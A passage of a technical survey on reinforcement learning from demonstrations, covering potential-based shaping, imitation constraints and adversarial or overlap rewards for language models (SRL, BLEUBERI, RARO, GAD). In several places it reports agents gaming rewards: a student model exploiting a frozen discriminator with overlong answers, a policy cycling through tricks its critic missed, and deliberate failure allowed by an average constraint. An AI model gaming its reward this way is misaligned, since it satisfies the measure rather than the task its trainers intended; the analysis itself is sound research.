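Other extra rewards cause the same problem. Brown University's slides describe a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball and ends up touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

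### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the conflict. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains by moving to a state with higher potential and loses by moving back. Without discounting, a loop earns nothing.

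The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory of n moves:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode ends, the designer sets the final potential to 0. If it never ends, the last term shrinks to 0 as γⁿ does, provided that the potential is bounded. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

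The sum can start at any state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. With shaping, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to keep the optimal policy.

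In the corridor, the designer can use w × exp(−d) as a potential instead of a reward. This potential depends on the time as well as the cell, but the terms cancel in the same way. The potential starts at w and ends at 0, so with γ = 1 every walk loses w, and opening the box scores exactly 1 more than not opening it for any w. This only works if the designer sets the final potential to 0. Otherwise, Catch-up loses nothing because it ends on the recorded cell, while Late loses 0.63w because it ends one cell away, and Catch-up wins again once w exceeds about 1.6.

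Shaping can still slow learning down. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.95 to one of 1 earns 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so the agent is penalized for making progress. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid the move. Subtracting 1 from every potential except the terminal state's, which stays at zero, turns the penalty into a reward of 0.05 and still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared shaping terms on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that it was much less sensitive to changes in the terms' scales.

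A potential built from a demonstration helps when the task reward is sparse, but it can't replace a missing task reward. The proof implies that if the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so Still is as good as Demonstration.

### Potentials built from demonstrations

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Through Shaping*, built a potential from similarity to demonstrated states:

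Φ(s, a) = max exp(−½ (s − ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − ŝ))

The maximum runs over the demonstrated states ŝ in which the demonstrator took action a, and the matrix Σ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance in each direction. The formula is the nearest-state rule with an exponential conversion, restricted to matching actions.

Because the potential depends on the action, the cancellation now gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the amount subtracted differs between actions. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to add Φ back when it compares actions. Alternatively, it can skip the shaping reward and start its value estimates at Φ. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these starting values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward.

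Brys and colleagues report that their method needed far fewer demonstrations than HAT, an earlier method that summarises demonstrations as rules. They also report that it learned faster and coped better with imperfect demonstrations. But several demonstrations can give the method conflicting guidance, because it treats every recorded action as desirable. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) therefore fits one reward to all the demonstrations and uses it as the potential. This reward is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it doesn't require a model of the environment.

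They also tried a potential that changes during training, so that the shaping reward would equal the learned reward R_D itself. The algorithm learns Φ as the value function for the reward −R_D. Once it has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −R_D + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R_D on average. But Φ is then minus the value of R_D, so an agent that adds Φ back when it chooses actions cancels the effect of the demonstration completely. If the agent doesn't add Φ back, it maximises the task reward plus R_D, which is the weighted sum again, with no guarantee that the optimal policy for the task stays optimal.

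Suay and colleagues tested the methods in a maze and in a version of Super Mario with 27 state variables. One person gave ten demonstrations in each.

| Method | Maze: episodes to pass the human average | Maze: total reward in training, thousands | Mario: episodes to pass the human average | Mario: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 110 | −152 | 11,000 | 1,410 |
| HAT | 135 | −150 | Never | 867 |
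| Similarity potential | 136 | −160 | 12,000 | 1,268 |
| Fixed IRL potential | 90 | −94 | 10,000 | 1,432 |
| Changing IRL potential | 115 | −114 | 4,000 | 1,399 |

The human averaged 1,224 points in Mario. Most agents ended above that, including the one without demonstrations, so the learned potentials sped up learning rather than raising the final score. Longer recordings also helped the agent collect more reward during training, but it finished at about the same level. In the maze, the similarity potential did worse than no demonstrations. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), the same group had found that the similarity potential can speed up learning on simpler tasks, while the IRL potential can be more resilient to bad demonstrations. Both still need tuning; Suay and colleagues multiplied the shaping rewards by 100 in the maze and by 1 in Mario.

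### Matching an imperfect demonstrator and then passing it

Instead of protecting the original optimum, a method can change the objective. POfD, which Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) introduced in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, maximises

expected return − λ × JS(ρ, ρ_E)

plus a small bonus for randomness in the policy. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures. A discriminator D estimates it, as in GAIL, and the reward for each step becomes

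r − λ log(1 − D(s, a))

This is the task reward plus GAIL's reward multiplied by λ.

POfD maximizes the task return plus a weighted imitation term, so it can give up some task return to imitate the demonstrations better. With an ideal discriminator, the weighted imitation term differs between any two policies by at most λ log 4 / (1 − γ), where λ is the weight. The policy that maximizes the sum therefore has a task return at most that far below the best possible. With γ = 0.99, this bound is about 139λ, so if completing the task gives a reward of 1, a weight of 0.001 lowers the task return by at most 0.14.

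The theoretical case for the extra term assumes that, early in training, the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's own by an average margin of at least δ. The demonstrator need not be optimal. Under this assumption, Kang and colleagues prove that staying close to the demonstrator raises the guaranteed improvement by up to δ / (1 − γ).

The experiments tested this with deliberately poor demonstrations from agents whose training was stopped early. The learning agent received one such trajectory (15 on Reacher) and a sparse reward, such as 1 for each unit of distance a walking robot covered. The comparison agent trained on the original dense reward. Scores use the dense reward except on Reacher, and the last column includes the standard deviation.

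| Task | Demonstration | Dense-reward agent | POfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −165 | −98.75 | −98.35 ± 9.35 |
| Cart-Pole | 49 | 500 | 500 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 ± 264 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 ± 647 |
| Walker | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 ± 395 |
| Double Pendulum | 520 | 8,400 | 9,116 ± 1,291 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 ± 2,015 |
| Reacher | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 ± 0.34 |

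These results are good evidence that an agent can surpass an imperfect demonstrator, because neither source of reward was enough alone. The same learning algorithm failed on most tasks when it had only the sparse reward. GAIL, which had only the demonstration, ended up performing about as well as the demonstrator on Mountain Car and several of the walking tasks. POfD's lead over the dense-reward agent is much less certain, since most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviation. The demonstrators also performed far below what the tasks allow, so the agent had a lot of room to improve on them.

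### A bonus smaller than the cost of waiting

Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, pay a bonus near demonstrated states. Their robot sees only camera images, so they measure distance in an embedding that they train to predict the effect of each action. The task reward is 100 for success and −1 for every other step. If the nearest demonstrated image is close enough, the agent also receives

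αᵏ × 1

where k is the number of steps from that image to success in the demonstration and α is below 1. "Close enough" means within the average distance between consecutive demonstrated images, or roughly one step.

The bonus never exceeds the penalty for a step, so an agent can't gain reward by waiting. With α = 0.9, waiting one step short of success still gives a net penalty of 0.1 per step, and waiting ten steps short gives 0.65. However, the bonus can make the agent prefer a longer route. Without discounting, following a demonstrated path of 11 steps gives a total net penalty of 4.1 before the final reward, while a six-step shortcut away from the path gives 5. Discounting the final reward by 0.99 per step is enough to make the agent prefer the shortcut.

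In simulation, the bonus slowed learning slightly at the start but helped most on the longest task, moving a drinks can, which takes about 100 steps. With five to ten demonstrations per task, a real arm took 26 minutes to learn to reach a target, 1 hour 40 minutes to learn to reach a randomly placed block and 2 hours 32 minutes to learn to open a drawer, with a 100 per cent success rate on each. Zhao and colleagues also replayed demonstrated steps more often and limited the value estimates to the possible range. Both changes helped in simulation, so the results on the real arm can't be attributed to the bonus alone.

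### Imitation subject to a minimum task performance

Wen and colleagues replace the weight with a constraint. Their method, ConsMimic, looks for the policy that

maximises v_style, subject to v_task ≥ α × v*

where v_style and v_task are the expected returns from imitation and from the task, and v* is the best task return so far. The designer chooses α, the share of that return that the agent must keep. A multiplier λ then sets the balance between the two rewards:

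A = σ(λ) A_task + (1 − σ(λ)) A_style

Each A measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, and σ maps λ into the range from 0 to 1. λ rises when task performance is below the threshold, giving the task more weight, and falls when performance is above it.

ConsMimic first trains the agent on the task reward alone to find a realistic v*, and starts imitation only after that policy has converged. This is the reverse of POfD's order. ConsMimic's order suits tasks such as following a commanded speed, where the reward is informative, but it can't help an agent that never finds the reward.

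Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic with demonstrations that fitted the task badly, such as human walking on flat ground for a humanoid that had to climb stairs. When imitation had half the total weight, the humanoid failed on stairs and stepping stones, but ConsMimic came close to the task performance of an agent without imitation and resembled the demonstration more. In another test, an arm had to reach a target, and the demonstration took a wavy path. With α = 1 the arm did not follow the waves, with 0.9 it followed some of them, and with 0.8 it reproduced them fully. On a real four-legged robot, mechanical energy fell by 14.5 per cent, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules, although the measurements varied by more than twice that difference.

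A constraint on the average can allow deliberate failure. With α = 0.9, the corridor agent with the slow motor must open the box in nine episodes out of ten. Its best policy is to walk to the box in nine and perform Catch-up in the tenth, which raises the average imitation reward from 4.34 to 4.68. A task in which every failure matters needs α close to 1.

### Learning from failed attempts

Success can also serve as a label. In *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a network learns a reward from successful and failed trajectories. Each state at step t of a trajectory with T steps gets a target of w(t) if the attempt succeeded and −w(t) if it failed, where

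w(t) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ, with f = (exp(αt) − 1) / (exp(αT) − 1)

Training minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs and these targets. With T = 8 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.06 at step 2, 0.40 at step 4, 0.93 at step 6 and 1 at the end, so late states get most of the credit for a success or blame for a failure. Li and colleagues want the reward to mark "trap states", where the agent can no longer succeed, such as when the robot has just pushed the object off the table. Training starts with successful demonstrations only. The agent then collects its own successes and failures, and the algorithm alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

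The method did best in mazes with traps. Its average return was 253 in one maze and 201 in a harder one, compared with 196 and 114 for the best alternatives. On a task in which an arm pushes an object, it scored −35, compared with −76 for the best alternative. On the mountain-car and reaching tasks, it did about as well as the best alternative. Removing either the failures or the successes slowed learning, and so did replacing the time weights with constant weights of 1 and −1. In the first maze, the agent also found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations contained. Early states have little weight in the reward, so the agent is free to start differently from the demonstrations.

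Some attempts fail without ending in a trap. In the corridor, Reversed reaches the key after six moves and then runs out of time. Cell 0 with the key gets a target of 0.06 from Demonstration and −0.93 from Reversed, so its learned reward is about −0.43, even though every successful walk must pass through it. More successes would correct this, but an agent that avoids the key won't produce them. Failures are most informative when they come from an irreversible mistake rather than a time limit.

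### When the demonstration should fade

A demonstration that is used only to help the agent find the task reward should lose influence once the agent finds the reward reliably. Kang and colleagues' assumption suggests that the demonstration stops being useful once the demonstrator's actions are no longer better than the agent's own. Their algorithm nevertheless keeps λ fixed, so an agent that outperforms the demonstrator is still penalized for acting differently.

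Reducing the imitation reward's weight on a fixed schedule is risky because an agent that loses this reward before its first success is back to a reward of zero. It is safer to base the reduction on a measured comparison, like the one ROT, the transport method, uses to reduce its cloning penalty, or on a threshold for task performance, as in ConsMimic. If the demonstration defines how the agent should do the task, as with a throwing style, the imitation reward shouldn't fade at all, and a constraint is a better choice.

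When demonstrations only set the starting values, their influence fades without a schedule because experience overwrites those values, but this can happen too early. In Suay and colleagues' maze, the agent that started from HAT's rules and the one that started from the similarity potential both matched or beat the human average in their first episode. Every step gave a reward of −1, so the demonstrated actions soon looked worse than untried ones. Both agents explored the untried actions and got worse, and they needed about 25 more episodes than the agent without demonstrations to pass the human average for good.

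## Do the two routes work for language models?

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning has improved these models a great deal in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. No program can reliably recognise a good poem or a sound financial analysis, but people have written many examples of both. In other tasks a checker exists, but the model almost never succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a correct answer.

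The terms carry over from robotics. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token or the next step of a solution, the demonstration is an expert's solution, and the policy is the model itself. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), an early proposal to align language models by inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations, points out that the problem is simpler in one way because the transitions are known and deterministic. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so training can start from any point in a demonstration.

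The four main methods below share a learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Fine-tuning already matches a distribution

The usual way to learn from expert answers is supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for text. It minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over recorded pairs of question x and answer y. With enough data, this average equals

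H(p_E) + KL(p_E ‖ π)

where p_E is the expert's distribution of answers and H is its entropy. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so fine-tuning minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert to the model. It is a distribution-matching method without a reward, and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the default when only the expert's text is available.

This divergence heavily penalizes omissions, which can be a problem for a model that can't reproduce everything the expert does. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, show this in an example with ten possible outputs, where the teacher's distribution has several peaks and the student's can have only one. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all ten outputs, whereas adversarial training concentrated it on outputs that the teacher favoured and the student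 could reach.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse when the examples are few and difficult. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 hard maths questions with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. Qwen's average score on four competition-level benchmarks fell from 24.6 to 16.6.

### Similarity to the expert's next step

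Deng and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the same data for a distance reward called supervised reinforcement learning (SRL). They cut each solution into its numbered steps. For step k, the model receives the question and the expert's first k − 1 steps, writes some private reasoning, and then commits to a step of its own. The reward is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and M is the total length of the passages that match in the same order. Output in the wrong format gets −1. The private reasoning doesn't affect the reward, so the model can reach the step in its own way.

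The correspondence rule is clock matching, but every comparison starts from the expert's own text, so an early mistake can't spoil later comparisons. For the same reason, the model doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes during this stage, which is also the weakness of cloning.

The formula compares wording, so a wrong step can earn a higher reward than a correct one. If the expert's step is "so x is greater than 1", the wrong step "so x is greater than 2" matches five of six words and earns 0.83. The correct step "which means 1 < x" earns 0.18, because only one of its five words and symbols can match in order. A reward like this can still work if correct steps resemble the expert's more often than wrong ones do. Deng and colleagues found that giving the model the title of the next step improved results further, perhaps because the title narrows down what the expert wrote.

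The table gives the mean of the seven benchmark scores they report for each model.

| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 24.5 |
| Same reward, starting partway through the solution (R³) | 26.6 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| SRL | 26.9 |
| SRL, then reward for a correct final answer | 28.3 |

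Deng and colleagues give SRL's average as 27.6, but the seven scores they list average 26.9. That puts SRL only just ahead of R³, which applies Salimans and Chen's idea of restarting near the end of a demonstration. On the 2024 AIME benchmark, SRL's lead of 16.7 to 13.3 per cent is one question out of 30. The gain also depends on discarding questions whose sampled steps all get nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, about the same as before training.

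The results are stronger in programming, where each step is a command. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 recorded sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps and trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on them. When told which files to change, the model fixed 14.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The starting model fixed 5.8 per cent, and a fine-tuned version of it, SWE-Gym-7B, fixed 8.4 per cent. When the models also had to find the files, they fixed 8.6, 3.2 and 4.2 per cent respectively. SWE-Gym-7B learned from different recordings, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. *DeepTool* (2026) applies the same step-by-step scheme to models that use tools, again rewarding the action but not the reasoning.

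### Overlap with a whole reference answer

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, score a complete answer by its overlap with a reference. They use BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is the weight given to each length. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. For an answer half as long as the reference, the penalty reduces the score to 37 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

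Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether BLEU picks the answer that people prefer. They used 889 questions from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. BLEU with five references matched the user's choice 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 to 78 per cent for two reward models trained on human preferences and 65.1 per cent for always choosing the longer answer. With references from a weak model, BLEU did worse than choosing by length. It also did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. This is evidence that overlap with a reference is a bad measure of correctness when the same answer can be written in many ways.

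They then trained three models on 5,000 questions, mostly writing tasks, chosen because the models' first answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, same number of updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
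| Trained reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU performs nearly as well as the reward model on two of the three models and takes a fraction of the compute. The case for using it instead of fine-tuning is much weaker. With the same number of updates, fine-tuning on the same references did better on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama, though Chang and colleagues caution that no comparison between the two kinds of training is strictly fair.

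On two of three sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BLEU made more accurate claims than the versions trained by fine-tuning or with the reward model. On the third, it tied with the reward-model version. Optimising overlap therefore did not produce obvious nonsense, but training did produce habits that the references don't explain. The smaller Qwen model began 51.6 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!", a phrase found in fewer than 1 per cent of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency the model already had.

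### A critic that compares two answers

*Inverse-RLignment* frames learning from expert answers as matching distributions of trajectories. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) write in *Escaping the Verifier* that *Inverse-RLignment* trained a classifier on the demonstrations and used the classifier to choose the best of several answers. Their own method, RARO, trains the classifier and the model together.

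RARO addresses a difficulty that fine-tuning can't easily handle. Many datasets contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. The probability of answer a to question q is then

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text z, far too many to list. Cai and colleagues therefore learn a reward r(a, q) for the answer alone. If the model maximises this reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model π_ref, the best policy is proportional to

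π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(a, q) / β)

This is the maximum-entropy formula, weighted by how likely each answer was before training. As in Ziebart and colleagues' method, the gradient raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the model's own.

In practice, a critic provides the reward. It sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the model's answers in unknown order. After some reasoning, it either picks the answer that it takes to be the expert's, rightly or wrongly, or declares a tie. For the maths task, the rewards are:

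| Critic's verdict | Reward for critic | Reward for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is less than 55 per cent sure does best by declaring a tie. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the policy gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random sequence of zeros and ones. One language model is both critic and policy, and GRPO updates it for both roles at once. Half of the critic's training comparisons use answers the policy gave earlier in training.

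Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a dataset of about 103,000 maths problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem from a prompt, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than the human-written one.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry wins, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
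| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward for making the expert's answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from a correctness checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The first two columns are the best evidence that an adversarial reward can teach a language model to answer correctly, because RARO was trained without the checker used to measure the results. Countdown is especially informative because a puzzle can have several solutions, so a correct answer need not resemble the expert's.

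DeepMath is an easier test of the critic than it looks, because the demonstration is only the final answer, which leaves little room for style. If the model's answer is identical to the expert's, the critic can't distinguish them and does best to declare a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. A simple checker also works by comparing a final answer with a reference. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 41.3 per cent, but only 36.9 per cent when the critic judged one answer at a time. Fine-tuning scored 35.7 per cent, so most of RARO's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared without the side-by-side comparison.

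Removing the old answers from the critic's training lowered the score to 35.4 per cent. The policy seemed to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and the critic eventually output a tie every time. On poetry, the rewards swung up and down even with the full method. Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, so it is unclear what the critic rewards in a poem.

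The trained critic remains useful, unlike the final discriminator in GAIL. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to run a knockout tournament among the answers, which raised accuracy to 68.4 per cent. RARO needed more training steps than training with a checker, and each step took 15 to 32 per cent longer.

### Style and length in distillation

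Chi and colleagues use a discriminator for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only the teacher's text. The discriminator gives each answer a score D, and training minimises

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ maps the difference into the range from 0 to 1. The student's reward is its own answer's score. Both networks first train for one pass on the teacher's answers, because a discriminator that can easily separate the two models gives little guidance. Without this preparation for the discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning's 49.2, whereas the full method scored 50.8.

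The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from real conversations. With GPT-4o as the judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. In almost all the comparisons judged by people, answers from GAD-trained models won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent of the time.

None of these tests checks whether answers are correct. Chi and colleagues credit GAD with capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but got a lower score, so copying phrases does not explain GAD's higher score. Length could explain some of GAD's advantage, since people in Chang and colleagues' data often preferred the longer answer. The GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 319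 for the fine-tuned student and 329 for the teacher. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by its GPT-4o score.

With the discriminator frozen, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which keeps updating the discriminator, remained stable for thousands of steps. RARO's collapse without old answers suggests that updating alone isn't always enough. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GAD. It shows that the learned reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains against, and it stabilises that reward by keeping some comparisons in use over time.

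Another response is to restrict the discriminator's inputs. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small discriminator on a short list of features of each answer, which makes the reward explicit and readable. They report improvements both with and without prior fine-tuning. As with Abbeel and Ng's highway features, the choice of features limits the reward, so the model is rewarded for being right only if a feature on the list reflects correctness.

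## Which route suits which problem?

The number of demonstrations does not by itself determine whether to use a distance reward or distribution matching. PWIL, which matches distributions, trained a simulated humanoid to run from a single demonstration, while SONIC used a distance reward to learn from 611 hours of motion capture. Both of these earlier examples are exceptions to the common rule that few demonstrations call for a distance reward and many call for distribution matching. The reasoning behind the rule is that one trajectory is enough to compute a distance but reveals little about how a demonstrator behaves in general.

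The number of demonstrations matters less than whether one of them fits the current episode. SONIC's policy receives the frames it should follow, so each episode has one relevant recording, even in a large collection. PWIL's humanoid starts every episode in nearly the same pose, so one recording covers most of what it encounters. If the table, the object and the robot's arm start in different places each time, the robot has neither advantage.

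### Few demonstrations of a varied task

Liu and Zhang (2026) studied this case in *Generalize and Guide*, using nine simulated tasks with 2 to 25 demonstrations each. In one task, an agent starts at a random point in a maze and must reach a fixed goal. In the other eight, a robot arm stacks blocks or operates doors, drawers, levers and the like, and the objects change position between episodes. The table gives success rates for four of their ten methods.

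| Method | Source of reward | Maze | Mean of eight arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 53.6% | 35.1% |
| Goal proximity | Learned closeness to the goal | 96.0% | 9.4% |
| GAIL | Discriminator | 53.2% | 33.7% |
| MPG | Discriminator trained on related tasks, plus closeness to demonstrated states | 94.1% | 79.6% |

With only two demonstrations, the goal-proximity reward nearly solves the maze, where a given position is the same distance from the goal in every episode. On the arm tasks, the same kind of reward does much worse than cloning. The agent started from a cloned policy, so practising with this reward seems to have made it worse. GAIL does no better than cloning in either column. Few demonstrations are therefore a good reason to use a distance reward only if each position's distance to the goal stays the same across episodes.

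With 200 demonstrations per task, cloning, GAIL and SQIL averaged 70 per cent over five tasks, although SQIL was given an easier version of the tasks. Cloning also benefits from more demonstrations, so a large collection doesn't by itself favour distribution matching.

MPG, Liu and Zhang's own method, makes up for missing demonstrations with recordings of other tasks. Its discriminator d receives a demonstration together with one step of behaviour, and estimates whether the step is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. It learns this from 200 demonstrations of each of 3 or 10 related tasks, with the agent's own steps as negative examples. A second network, p, estimates how many steps the agent needs to get back to a demonstrated state. Training raises p on the agent's states as far as two constraints allow:

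p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every move from s to s′, and p = 0 in demonstrated states

The first constraint means that a state can be at most one step further away than the state that follows it. The reward is

r = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

With ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, getting one step closer earns 0.1. As with potential-based shaping, moving back and forth earns nothing. In the corridor, the demonstration passes through every cell, so p would be zero everywhere and all guidance would have to come from d.

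MPG had the highest average on eight of the nine tasks. On one of those eight, locking a door, its lead of 57.6 to 52.0 per cent was well within the uncertainty. Removing either part of the reward lowered performance. The related demonstrations must come from the same robot in the same kind of environment, and training took millions of steps.

### One learner, three rewards

An experiment that changes only the reward is more informative than a comparison of complete systems. In *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution*, Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and compared three rewards: an adversarial one, one based on clock matching and one based on transport. Each task had 16 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, which did not include actions.

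They also tested each reward with a second training signal, called MAAD. A model learns from the agent's experience which action leads from one state to the next. It estimates the actions missing from the demonstrations, and the policy learns to imitate these estimates while it maximises the reward. The table shows eight of the eleven tasks, with scores as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

| Task | Adversarial | Clock | Transport | Adversarial, MAAD | Clock, MAAD | Transport, MAAD |
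|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97 | 0 | 2 | 89 | 20 | 64 |
| Walker2d | 101 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 5 | 3 |
| Ant | 101 | −3 | −5 | 106 | 99 | 101 |
| Humanoid | 102 | 3 | 2 | 100 | 6 | 101 |
| Cheetah-Run | 14 | 15 | 9 | 106 | 95 | 97 |
| Walker-Walk | 8 | 6 | 8 | 88 | 14 | 7 |
| Quadruped-Run | 15 | 12 | 13 | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| Dog-Run | 4 | 3 | 4 | 26 | 107 | 104 |

In the first four tasks, from OpenAI Gym, the robot starts in nearly the same pose each time. In the last four, from the DeepMind Control Suite, starting poses vary widely. Without the inferred actions, the adversarial reward succeeded on the Gym tasks, but no reward succeeded on the Control Suite tasks. The adversarial method also used only 800 of the 16,000 recorded samples, while the other two methods used all of them. This is the opposite of what the common rule predicts.

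Part of the adversarial reward's advantage may come from its positive sign, which favours staying upright in the Gym tasks where a fall ends the episode. The sign can't explain the advantage in HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early. The distance rewards also lacked DeepMimic's aids, such as exponentials and starts from recorded poses. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a bare distance reward, but its evidence against a carefully designed one is weak.

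With the inferred actions, the choice of reward makes almost no difference on Ant and Quadruped-Run. The adversarial reward does best on the walkers, and the other two do best on Dog-Run. Cândido Ramos and colleagues suspect that the walkers are difficult because several actions can produce the same movement. However, on Walker-Walk the inferred actions were much more accurate with the adversarial reward (R² of 0.71, where 1 is perfect) than with clock matching (R² of −0.15). It seems more likely that the model learns to infer actions poorly because an agent that never learns to walk gives it no experience of walking to learn from.

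Other comparisons that use the same learner also find no method clearly better. In Dong and colleagues' offline tests, the nearest-state reward often performed as well as the transport reward. ADD, which learns its weights, tracked large motion collections no more accurately than DeepMimic, which uses fixed weights.

### A distance reward for driving

Abbeel and Ng objected to path-following rewards for driving because traffic differs on every drive. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replaying recorded traffic. Its simulator puts the agent's car into a recorded scene and moves all the other cars exactly as they moved in the recording, so the recorded driver's path remains a sensible reference throughout. There are about 270,000 scenes, each 15 seconds long and supplying one path.

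Let δ be the distance between the agent's car and the recorded position at the same step, κ the distance the recorded car travelled since the previous step, and v and v̂ the two cars' speeds. The reward is

r = 0.7 × exp(−δ / (3(κ + ε))) + 0.3 × exp(−|v − v̂| / 4)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by κ allows larger errors at higher speed. If the recorded car moved 10 metres in the last step, a position error of 10 metres still gives 0.72 in the first exponential. If it moved 1 metre, the same error gives 0.04. When the recorded car stands still, κ is zero and almost any position error reduces the first term to nothing, so an agent that stops a metre short at a red light earns only the speed term. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car leaves the road, hits something or departs too far from the recorded speed.

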